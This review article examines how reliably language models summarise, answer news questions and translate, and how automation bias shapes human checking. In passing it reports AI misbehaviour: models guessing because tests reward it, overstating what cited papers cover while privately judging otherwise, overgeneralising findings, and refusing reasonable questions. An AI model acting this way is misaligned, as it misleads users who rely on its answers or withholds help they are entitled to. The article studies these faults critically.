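# Delegating critical thinking to AI: which tasks language models do reliably and where human judgement is still needed

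## Delegation, reliance and automation bias

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text. People now use them for work that used to take their own reading, writing and reasoning, from summarising a report to suggesting a diagnosis. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. They described the systems' ability as "jagged", meaning that the systems are good at some hard tasks but poor at others that look simpler. An impressive answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that the next answer will be good.

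To delegate a task is to have someone or something else do it while still depending on the result. People have long delegated to assistants, accountants and calculators. With language models they can also delegate critical thinking, which here means weighing evidence, noticing what is missing, and deciding whether a conclusion follows. A user delegates nearly all of this by asking a model whether a report's conclusions hold up, and none of it by asking for spelling corrections. Many requests that sound clerical delegate some of it. Summarising a document, for example, involves deciding what matters in it.

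A person can hand over the work and still judge the result, and most advice on using AI assumes that people will. Well before language models existed, psychologists were studying whether people actually do so.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

In many experiments on advice, one party recommends an answer and another makes the decision. When the adviser is an AI system, each decision falls into one of four categories.

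| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance more broadly, to include delegating a decision that the person should have kept. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this broader definition and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. An advantage of the narrower definition is that experimenters can count the cases that meet it.

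Both terms describe what people do, which may differ from what they feel. Trust is an attitude, and as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people can also rely on a system because they want to save time or reduce their workload. A survey showing that people distrust AI is therefore weak evidence of whether they check its work.

Agreement with the model is also a poor measure of appropriate reliance. A user who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time, without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the alternatives and favour measures of whether people can distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Researchers usually ask people for their own answer, show them the advice, then ask for a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses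 this sequence to separate people who abandon a correct answer for bad advice from those who keep a wrong answer despite good advice.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios to describe how people respond to AI advice. Relative reliance on AI is the share of cases in which a person switched to the model's answer, out of those where the person began wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person began right and the model was wrong. Someone who switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and holds firm in 4 of 10 of the second scores 0.75 and 0.40. This person is fairly good at taking good advice but bad at resisting bad advice, a difference that a single agreement rate would hide.

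There is little evidence for such measures. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that met their criteria among 729 search results, and 20 of those studies used novices as participants. The measures also fit delegation poorly, because someone who asks a model for a summary has usually not written one first, so there is no initial answer to compare.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants a chatbot built on GPT-4, a model released in 2023, and inserted plausible falsehoods into its responses during a quiz, an article summary and a trip-planning task. They then measured how much of the false material reached the final answers. Participants who over-relied most tended to skip reading the task at the start and to copy whole blocks of text. Some hesitated over a false statement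 and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but accepted the statement anyway. Asking the same model again gave them no independent evidence, although it had felt like checking. The researchers pushed participants towards reliance by telling them to use the chatbot and setting time limits that made its help necessary, so the study is more informative about these habits than about the overall level of error.

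### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output without checking it, or to stop looking for problems when the aid flags none. The idea comes largely from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were taking over navigation and fault detection, and psychologists wanted to know how this affected pilots' vigilance. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance, from its disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped.

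The best-known experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design more fully. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. They worked a joystick continuously to keep a marker aligned with a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Each student faced 100 such events over eight runs of about eight minutes.

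Half the students also had a computer aid that announced events and displayed instructions. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. By design, the aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Overlooking a problem because the aid did not flag it is called an omission error. Following wrong advice from an aid is a commission error. Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, although the gauge or map that contradicted the advice was on the same screen. Only one student made none, and nearly a quarter made all six.

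On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so they underrated it but still followed it. Too high an opinion of the aid is therefore at best a partial explanation for their errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, and among those who believed that it made their own responses more accurate.

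That last belief was correct. Across all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for the unaided students. In the abstract of the 1999 paper, Skitka and colleagues stress that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which holds for the events where the aid failed and the participant was the only safeguard.

A follow-up with 144 students tested some obvious remedies. Skitka had some students work in pairs, told some that they must verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to the aid's messages for half of them. None of these measures reliably reduced errors of either kind. Explicitly teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 with ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. This may be because people can question a wrong instruction but get no cue when one is missing.

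Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained the bias as a problem of attention. People become complacent about automation when they have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their limited attention. Because the automated task seems to be in hand, they attend to the others. On this account, people can stop checking without being lazy or having blind faith in the automation, and experts are as susceptible as beginners.

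The simulator results only partly fit this account. The joystick task did compete for attention. But if the aid had freed some of that attention, one would expect the students who had it to track the target better than the others or to find the work easier, and they did neither.

Applying these findings to language models also requires caution. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has no joystick to operate and can take as long as they like, which should help. But the students in the simulator could glance at a gauge that was always right, while a person reading a summary or a legal argument rarely has anything similar to check against.

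### Why a fluent answer can be false

An unsupported claim, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a statement in a model's output that neither its source nor the facts support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such claims to two causes. The first is how a model initially learns, by predicting text from an enormous collection of documents. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model learns them well. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears once or never in the collection, the model has little basis for predicting it, though it can still produce a well-formed date. The paper proves a rough lower bound for an idealised case: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.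 The second cause is how models are tested. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give that answer zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so developers who select models by their test scores end up selecting for guessing.

Ranking language models by accuracy can put one model ahead of another even when it gives almost three times as many false answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models from that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%.

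The same group later tested a simple remedy in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since overtaken by newer models, answer every question twice and withhold the answer if the two versions disagreed. The models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which lowered their headline scores. The mathematical part of the group's case concerns the first stage of training. The part about incentives concerns how companies choose between models, and is persuasive but harder to prove.

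Language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, so readers can't tell the two apart by the wording. Readers have long treated careful prose as a sign that the writer took care over the facts. That inference fails with a language model, because the same process produces both a well-written sentence and the false date in it.

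### How accurate a person and a model are together

The accuracy of a model alone does not settle how often its user will be right. Let p be the model's accuracy. Let k be the chance that the person ends up right after right advice, and r the chance that the person ends up right after wrong advice. Their joint accuracy is

A = p·k + (1 − p)·r

Under-reliance lowers k and over-reliance lowers r.

In the simulator experiment, the aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, so p = 0.88. On those events the aided students gave 83.03 correct responses, so k is about 0.944. On the other twelve they avoided an error 5.64 times, so r = 0.47. Joint accuracy is therefore 0.88 × 0.944 + 0.12 × 0.47, or about 0.887, which matches the 88.67% that Skitka reports. The aid alone would have scored 88%, so the students added less than one percentage point. The twelve events were not difficult, since the unaided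 group got nearly all of them right, as calculated by subtracting its score on the 88 events from its total. Had the aided students done as well on them, joint accuracy would have been about 95%.

A person reviewing a model's answers improves accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they overrule right ones. If p is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and k is the share of its right answers the reviewer keeps, then (1 − p)·r must be greater than p·(1 − k). This becomes harder as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half its errors but wrongly overrules 3% of its right answers, their joint accuracy is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 96%, which is lower than the model's accuracy alone.

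The share of errors a user catches (r) does not stay fixed as the model's accuracy (p) rises. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it, and a person who has seen a hundred good answers has less reason to read the next one closely. If a model improves from 90% to 95% accuracy, but its user, who never rejects a right answer, relaxes and catches 20% of errors instead of 60%, their joint accuracy stays at 96%. Legal duties of human review depend on r being well above zero, so someone has to measure it.

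### When a check is worth its cost

The time and skill needed to tell whether an output is right vary enormously between tasks. Anyone can confirm a shop's opening hours with a phone call, but checking a translation into a language the user cannot read requires another translator. Models also produce text much faster than people can examine it. Liu and colleagues count this among the reasons for over-reliance, since a large volume of new text takes more effort to verify and tempts readers to mistake length and fluency for accuracy.

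A check pays for itself when

e·d·L > c

where e is the error rate of the output, d the share of errors that the check catches, L the loss that an uncaught error would cause, and c the cost of the check. Suppose that 2% of outputs contain an error, a check catches half of them, and each check costs 5 pounds' worth of time. If an error would cost 2,000 pounds, a check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 20 pounds on average and is well worth making. If an error would cost 100 pounds, the check saves 1 pound and wastes 4. The break-even loss is 500 pounds. A hasty check that catches only a tenth of the errors, at the same cost, would not pay until the loss reached 2,500.

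So it is sometimes sensible not to check. A person who accepts a wrong answer when the stakes are low has over-relied by the definition in the table above, but skipping the check may still have been a good decision. Measures based on outcomes cannot distinguish such a decision from blind acceptance, a weakness that Liu and colleagues also identify.

The inequality is hard to apply because the user seldom knows e. The relevant error rate is the one for this model on this kind of question, worded this way, and a published average is a poor guide to it when ability is as uneven as Bengio and colleagues describe. The value of d is also uncertain, particularly if the user checks the answer only by rereading it and finding it plausible. Finally, c and L may fall on different people, as when an employee in a hurry saves 5 pounds' worth of time by skipping the check and the client bears the loss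 of 2,000 pounds.

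## Summaries of documents and of the news

A chatbot has more to do when it summarises the news than when it summarises a document. If someone pastes in a forty-page report and asks for the main points, the model condenses the text it was given, and the user can check the result against the original. If someone asks what happened in yesterday's election, the system also has to search for sources, choose among them and attribute each claim to the right one. If it chooses an outdated page, its answer will be wrong even if it summarises the page faithfully. If a system finds suitable sources for 90% of questions and condenses them properly 90% of the time, only about 81% of its answers will be sound.

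Users can slip from one task into the other without noticing. A student who gives a chatbot the title of a scientific paper may think they have supplied the text, but a chatbot that cannot access the full paper may work from the abstract, the short summary at the start. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), one model judged how strong papers' main results were from different parts of the text. In some fields, it usually judged the results to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, where authors tend to hedge more.

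### Summaries of hospital records

Some of the best evidence on how well models summarise a supplied text comes from hospitals, where doctors already write summaries that researchers can compare with a model's. When a patient goes home, a doctor writes a discharge summary to tell the family doctor what happened and what should happen next. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' summaries with summaries of the same stays by GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The study covered 292 patients who left the University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands during one week of April 2025. Two clinicians from a pool of eight scored each pair from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing which summary the model had written.

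The model's and the physicians' summaries both had a median total of 14 out of 15. The model's scored lower on completeness (a median of 4.5 against 5) and higher on conciseness (5 against 4.5), with no significant difference in correctness. Length may explain both differences, since the model's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204. The equal totals also depend on giving conciseness the same weight as completeness, which is hard to justify if the missing item is a drug.

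The model and the physicians were less evenly matched when clinicians were asked whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both reviewers said yes to 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. Both said no to nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. Of the 584 individual answers about the model's summaries, 52 were no, four times as many as the 13 for the physicians'.

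Mehri and colleagues suggest that some reviewers may have recognised the model's style and marked its summaries down. A simpler explanation is that a median doesn't show how bad the worst summaries were. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Of those, ten left out the course of the illness, nine the plan for managing it and five the medication.

The reviewers could not see the patients' records. They reported no invented content, but they could not have told a plausible false dose from a true one. They could notice a missing treatment plan, because every discharge summary should have one, but not a missing test result that nothing in the text hinted at. The researchers point out that family doctors cannot see the records either, so the study is a fair measure of how recipients would judge such summaries, but a weaker measure of how well the summaries match the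 records.

Physicians who can open the original notes complain mostly about information missing from the summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments at the University of California, San Diego, from ten physicians who tried a tool that summarizes a patient's earlier notes. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the physicians used it in August and September 2024. Their comments on 147 summaries included 46 reports of missing information and five of errors. One summary left out that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes mentioned it. In one of the five errors, the summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiology note had "severe", a difference that can affect whether the patient needs an operation.

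Some of those gaps arose because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments), so it sometimes covered only two or three notes. Newer models have largely removed this limit. The physicians chose what to comment on, so the counts reflect what they noticed rather than how often each fault occurred. The imbalance was probably larger than the counts suggest, because Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect than invented information. They also cite a more systematic count by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which found rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for left-out content in summaries of 450 clinical notes.

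Other researchers have found the opposite order. *Summarization of Narrative Clinical Data of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models, and found that incorrect statements were the most common error, followed by omissions. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55 on a scale where 3 meant fully faithful, although a single person scored only 51 of the outputs. The format may have contributed, because each model had to write 150 to 200 words from a record with seven fields and so had little need to leave anything out. A model that has to reduce weeks of notes to 124 words must omit far more and has less room to add unsupported claims.

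Summaries of long documents typically err by leaving content out, and this takes more work to check for than a false statement. A reader who doubts a statement in a summary can search the source for it, but finding what is missing requires reading the source, after which the reader no longer needs the summary. A doctor who overlooks the transplant because the summary did not mention it makes an omission error, like the students in the flight simulator.

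Physicians sometimes prefer a model's summary to a doctor's. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, studied the single sentence with which an emergency physician opens a patient's notes. Physicians compared 99 such sentences with versions by GPT-4o, without knowing who had written which. They rated the model's sentences 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the physicians' 3.40, and also rated the model's higher for completeness and usefulness. They preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, and called 11 a tie.

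Unlike the Groningen reviewers, these reviewers had source notes to check against. But they judged both sentences only against the notes from earlier visits that the model had received. The physician had usually also seen the patient, so reviewers could count anything the physician learned at the bedside as unsupported. The physicians had also written their sentences during real shifts, in a job with 12 or 13 interruptions an hour. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o can condense a file into one sentence, but weaker evidence that its sentence describes the patient better than the physician's.

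Asking doctors whether they would sign a summary is a more demanding test than asking them to rate it. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, gave junior doctors at Imperial College's hospitals in London the clinical notes and asked whether they would sign discharge summaries written by a late-2023 version of GPT-4. The doctors would have signed three of the nine summaries unchanged and five after minor changes, and refused one. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but as in the larger studies, most of the summaries were usable and most needed correction by someone who knew the case.

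### Are human summaries still better?

The hospital tools ran on models from 2023 and 2024. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models on a wider range of texts. Between March and May 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 summarised Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. Each collection already had summaries written by people.

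For 1,820 of the documents, three paid raters each saw the source, the human summary and the five models' summaries, in random order and without labels. They scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (how much of the important content it contains), faithfulness (whether it agrees with the source), coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the type of text. Human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence.

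Human summaries scored higher on informativeness than language models' summaries, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the scientific papers and by 0.54 points for the longest third. The models' summaries are therefore least complete for long documents, which people have the most reason to delegate.

Several earlier studies had found that people preferred models' summaries, and in 2023 Pu and colleagues called their paper *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found the reverse and offer three explanations. One is that earlier raters gave a single overall preference, and people can prefer a smooth text even if it contains less. This is plausible, but the study's own data do not support it well, because its raters also ranked the summaries overall and still preferred the human ones. Perhaps scoring informativeness and faithfulness beforehand made the raters give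 them more weight.

Another possible explanation for the reversal is that language models judged the summaries in some studies, and models tend to favour their own writing. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues included each model's scores for its own summaries, GPT-5.4 went from slightly behind the human writers on coherence to slightly ahead. But human summaries still led on informativeness and faithfulness, so self-preference can explain only part of the reversal.

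Their last explanation is that many tests count anything absent from the source as an error. A journalist who writes up a paper on gene editing may add a sentence on what gene editing is, which is true and helpful but not in the paper. When automatic checkers could consult only the source, they found support for 69% of the claims in human summaries of scientific papers and about 74% in the models' summaries. When the checkers could also consult the web, the human summaries scored higher. For the other four types of text, human summaries scored higher even when the checkers could consult only the source. The checkers are also imprecise. Using only the source, they found support for just 85% of the claims in the EU's official summaries of its laws, and it is unlikely that the other 15% were all invented.

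The results probably also depend on which texts are tested. Research on summaries has concentrated on English news and dialogue, and short news stories are among the easiest texts to condense. A model could match people on these and still do worse than them on a novel or a long scientific paper.

The way the raters were chosen limits what their scores can show. Of 787 people who took a qualifying test, 167 passed. Candidates passed if their scores on 20 sample documents agreed closely with those of a subject expert, with one expert for each of the five types of text. Researchers need some such filter, because careless raters would reward whatever reads well. But this filter selected people who already judged summaries as the five experts did. Their agreement with one another is therefore partly a product of the selection, and their scores cannot show what ordinary readers would prefer. Faithfulness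 is particularly hard to rate because it requires close reading of the source, and a paid rater given several chapters of a novel and six summaries has a strong incentive to skim.

The human summaries had been public for some time and the models might have seen them in training, so the researchers commissioned 120 new ones. The humans' lead over the models on informativeness and faithfulness then grew for every type of text. The researchers also asked the models to list the main claims before writing, or to review and correct a draft. Both methods narrowed the gap slightly but did not close it.

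However, the people who wrote the new summaries had up to two hours for each. Someone who delegates a summary to a model would often otherwise skim the document or not read it at all, and would seldom have two hours of a careful person's time to use instead. The study did not compare the models with skimming or not reading.

### Conclusions that grow in the summary

A summary can also mislead without a false number or an invented fact. Suppose that a paper reports:

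*Among 212 adults with mild insomnia, those who took the drug for eight weeks fell asleep 11 minutes sooner, on average, than those who took a placebo.*

A model might condense this to:

*The drug helps people with insomnia fall asleep faster.*

The second sentence covers severe insomnia, children and years of use, none of which the trial examined, even though it seems to follow from the first. It also leaves out how small the benefit was. Overgeneralisation means stating a conclusion more broadly than the source does. It is closely related to omission, because the missing detail is usually the one that limited the claim.

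Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three signs of overgeneralization. Two appear in the insomnia example, where a claim about particular participants becomes a claim about a whole category of people, and the past tense becomes the present. The third is a description that turns into advice, such as "doctors should consider the drug for insomnia". They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and counted how many showed at least one of these signs.

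Of the 100 medical abstracts in the sample, 20 already contained a broad conclusion, so faithful summaries would score about 20% in the table below. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo in a first round that began in 2024, and the other four models in March 2025.

| Model | Broad conclusions after a plain request | Broad conclusions after a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
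| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that this resembles how people who try not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test this. A user who adds "be accurate" to a request has no grounds for assuming that it improved the summary.

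The paper concludes that Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. This is statistically correct but a little generous, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest in the test, drew them in 40% of its summaries. That was twice the rate in the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The older Claude 2 drew them in 19%.

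Expert human writers can do better. For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for other doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, while the models' were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad conclusions. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is larger than the ratio between the shares of summaries with broad conclusions. If 30% of the specialists' summaries contained one, for example, about 68% of the models' would, a little over twice the share.

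The models would probably look better if they were compared with less careful human writing. University press offices have reasons to exaggerate, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, and researchers overgeneralise too. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), 52.5% of abstracts of papers that evaluate AI generalise from tests of particular models to AI as a whole.

A weakness of the method is that it counts grammatical forms rather than misled readers. One of the paper's examples of overgeneralisation is a summary that says coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract said it "did not result in" more of them. Few readers would act differently on the two versions. The insomnia example would mislead more people, but the method would count each example as one overgeneralisation.

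Newer models have since replaced all ten, and no one appears to have repeated the test on the models of late 2026. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated unqualified scientific conclusions more highly than either laypeople or scientists did, which suggests a reason the habit might persist. The closest study to a repeat is Zyskind's *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable and four other recent models for a related fault. Zyskind asked the models whether anyone had already studied a given research question. For 40 of the questions, he knew that no one had, because they came from newly accepted conference papers that he had kept out of the models' search results.

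The models often overstated how much the papers they cited had covered. They described a cited paper as answering the question, or nearly so, 43 times, and were wrong in 34 of those cases. When Zyskind gave them the papers separately and asked how closely each one addressed the question, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. GPT-6 Astra had the widest gap between its judgements and its written answers. When asked for a yes or no, it correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately and had larger gaps. Other AI models classified the answers, so the exact percentages may be imprecise.

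Zyskind's results suggest that having a model check its claims against the source is more useful than asking it to be accurate. In another part of the study, three of the models checked their own claims about individual papers, using the full text where it was available. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 right ones. In contrast, Liu, Zhou and colleagues found in 2026 that asking a follow-up question in the same conversation did little to help chatbot users. Zyskind's models may have done better because they started a new session with the source and one narrow question.

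### Questions about the news

When a chatbot answers a question about current events, errors may come from its sources as well as from how it summarizes them. The largest study of such answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%.

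The 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue, though news reports often treat it as the share that were false. Besides accuracy, the journalists assessed whether an answer separated opinion from fact, gave enough context and credited its sources properly. A correct answer with a missing or misleading attribution could therefore count as faulty. If every major accuracy problem counted as a significant issue, about 25% of the answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem. The companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists the faults that assistants produce, including made-up links, an over-confident tone and refusals to answer reasonable questions.

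Sourcing still matters because readers need it to check anything else in an answer. But one assistant, Gemini, raised the headline figure. According to the EBU's announcement, which Library Learning Space republished, Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

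The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because AI assistants use their journalism and compete with them for readers. EBU (2025) used the findings to press regulators to enforce existing laws. This does not make the journalists' judgements wrong, and professionals are well placed to spot a distorted news story. But the journalists did not apply the same criteria to search results, newspaper articles or a friend's account of the news for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much worse off a person is for asking a chatbot.

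The figures, from October 2025, are also becoming dated. They showed some improvement on a smaller BBC study from February 2025. The EBU said that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the same figures when the EBU called for stronger rules in July 2026. By then the assistants had changed, and the share of people who use chatbots for news had risen from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey.

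A more recent test did compare chatbots with search engines. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, to write questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They put the questions to popular chatbots and search engines. In August, Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and passed them on uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. People may feel that they have "asked AI" whether they read one of these summaries or open a chatbot, but the quality of the answers can be quite different.

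This result is compatible with the EBU's. Well-known propaganda usually has published rebuttals, so a system that finds and condenses several pages has a good chance of finding one. A search engine returns a list of links, and the user has to work out which are reliable. The EBU's journalists asked about the news in general, where often no one has published a correction, and marked answers down for faults that the NPR test was not designed to measure. Some of the systems may also be more than a year of product updates apart, and the two studies cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to progress.

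A chatbot can debunk a false story and still rely on the outlet behind it for something else. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found in September 2026 that chatbots were presenting material from Russian state outlets under sanctions. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Checking each sentence against a source would not reveal this problem, because each sentence might pass.

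Few users check an answer's sentences against the sources, whether or not they trust the answer. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reported in July that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so the true share may be lower. Users who open a link still have to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim, and they can't tell from the page whether the system passed over a more reliable source.

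## Translation

People mostly ask for translations of texts they cannot read, so they usually can't check a translation against the original as they could a summary. They have to rely on how good the system is in general, since fluent wording is little evidence of accuracy.

Much of what researchers know about translation quality comes from a yearly competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Companies and universities have their systems translate new texts, and people score the results. The latest round, WMT26 (2026), covered 23 language pairs, such as English to Thai and Czech to German. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results for 16 of the pairs from the scores the organisers released. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first among 44 entries. Machine translations that people corrected came second when each document counted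 equally, and eighth when each passage did.

The human lead over the best systems is probably small. Kanojia and colleagues built their own entry from the output of seven models. On passages where annotators had scored both, it trailed human translations written from scratch by 5.7 points out of 100. It trailed the average of six leading systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, by 5.9 points. The similar gaps suggest that the best systems and the human translators were about level, though the two comparisons use different passages and human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs.

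### How annotators score a translation

Annotators compare the translation with the original, mark each stretch of text that contains an error, and grade the error as minor or major. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, describe the two usual schemes. In Error Span Annotation, which WMT uses for most languages, the annotator then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the annotator also names the type of each error, such as an omission or a mistranslation, and a formula subtracts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. A passage with one major and two minor errors therefore loses 7 points.

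Annotators often disagree. When Almaghout and colleagues compared annotations of the same translations from 2023, only about half of the errors one annotator marked overlapped with an error another had marked. The Chinese technology company Tencent found similar disagreement while testing its translation models for *Hy-MT3* (2026). Ten annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged nearly 16 points out of 100. One annotator's score for one passage is therefore weak evidence of its quality, though averages over hundreds of passages are much steadier.

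This is why WMT groups systems into clusters. Two systems share a cluster if the difference between their average scores could easily be due to chance. A human translation in the top cluster has at least tied for first place. If it is in a lower cluster, at least one system did clearly better.

### People against machines

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations reached the top cluster for only six of 15 language pairs in the 2025 round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in 14 pairs. *REBEAL* (2026), which draws on earlier WMT rounds, also concludes that human translations are no longer the best available. However, the human entry is a translation that the organisers obtained for the test, so a model that beats it would not necessarily beat the best translators.

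Human translators did better in 2026, but this is poor evidence that they have overtaken the models again. WMT26's organisers gave the translators new instructions and had annotators score translations by comparing them with one another. They also planned to include fewer commercial models. Any of these changes could have raised the ranking of the human translations.

Speech was the hardest material to translate in 2025, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that already contained errors. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 out of 100 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshot. Annotators judged the second group against the video or image itself, so transcription errors lowered the score.

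Kocmi and colleagues also found that literary texts were the easiest to translate, which can be explained by how they chose the texts. They had enough news, speech and social media posts to keep only the most difficult, but not enough fiction to do the same. The English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would translate a demanding novel. More specialised tests in the same round showed that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard spelling and grammar, technical terms, and the choice of grammatical gender.

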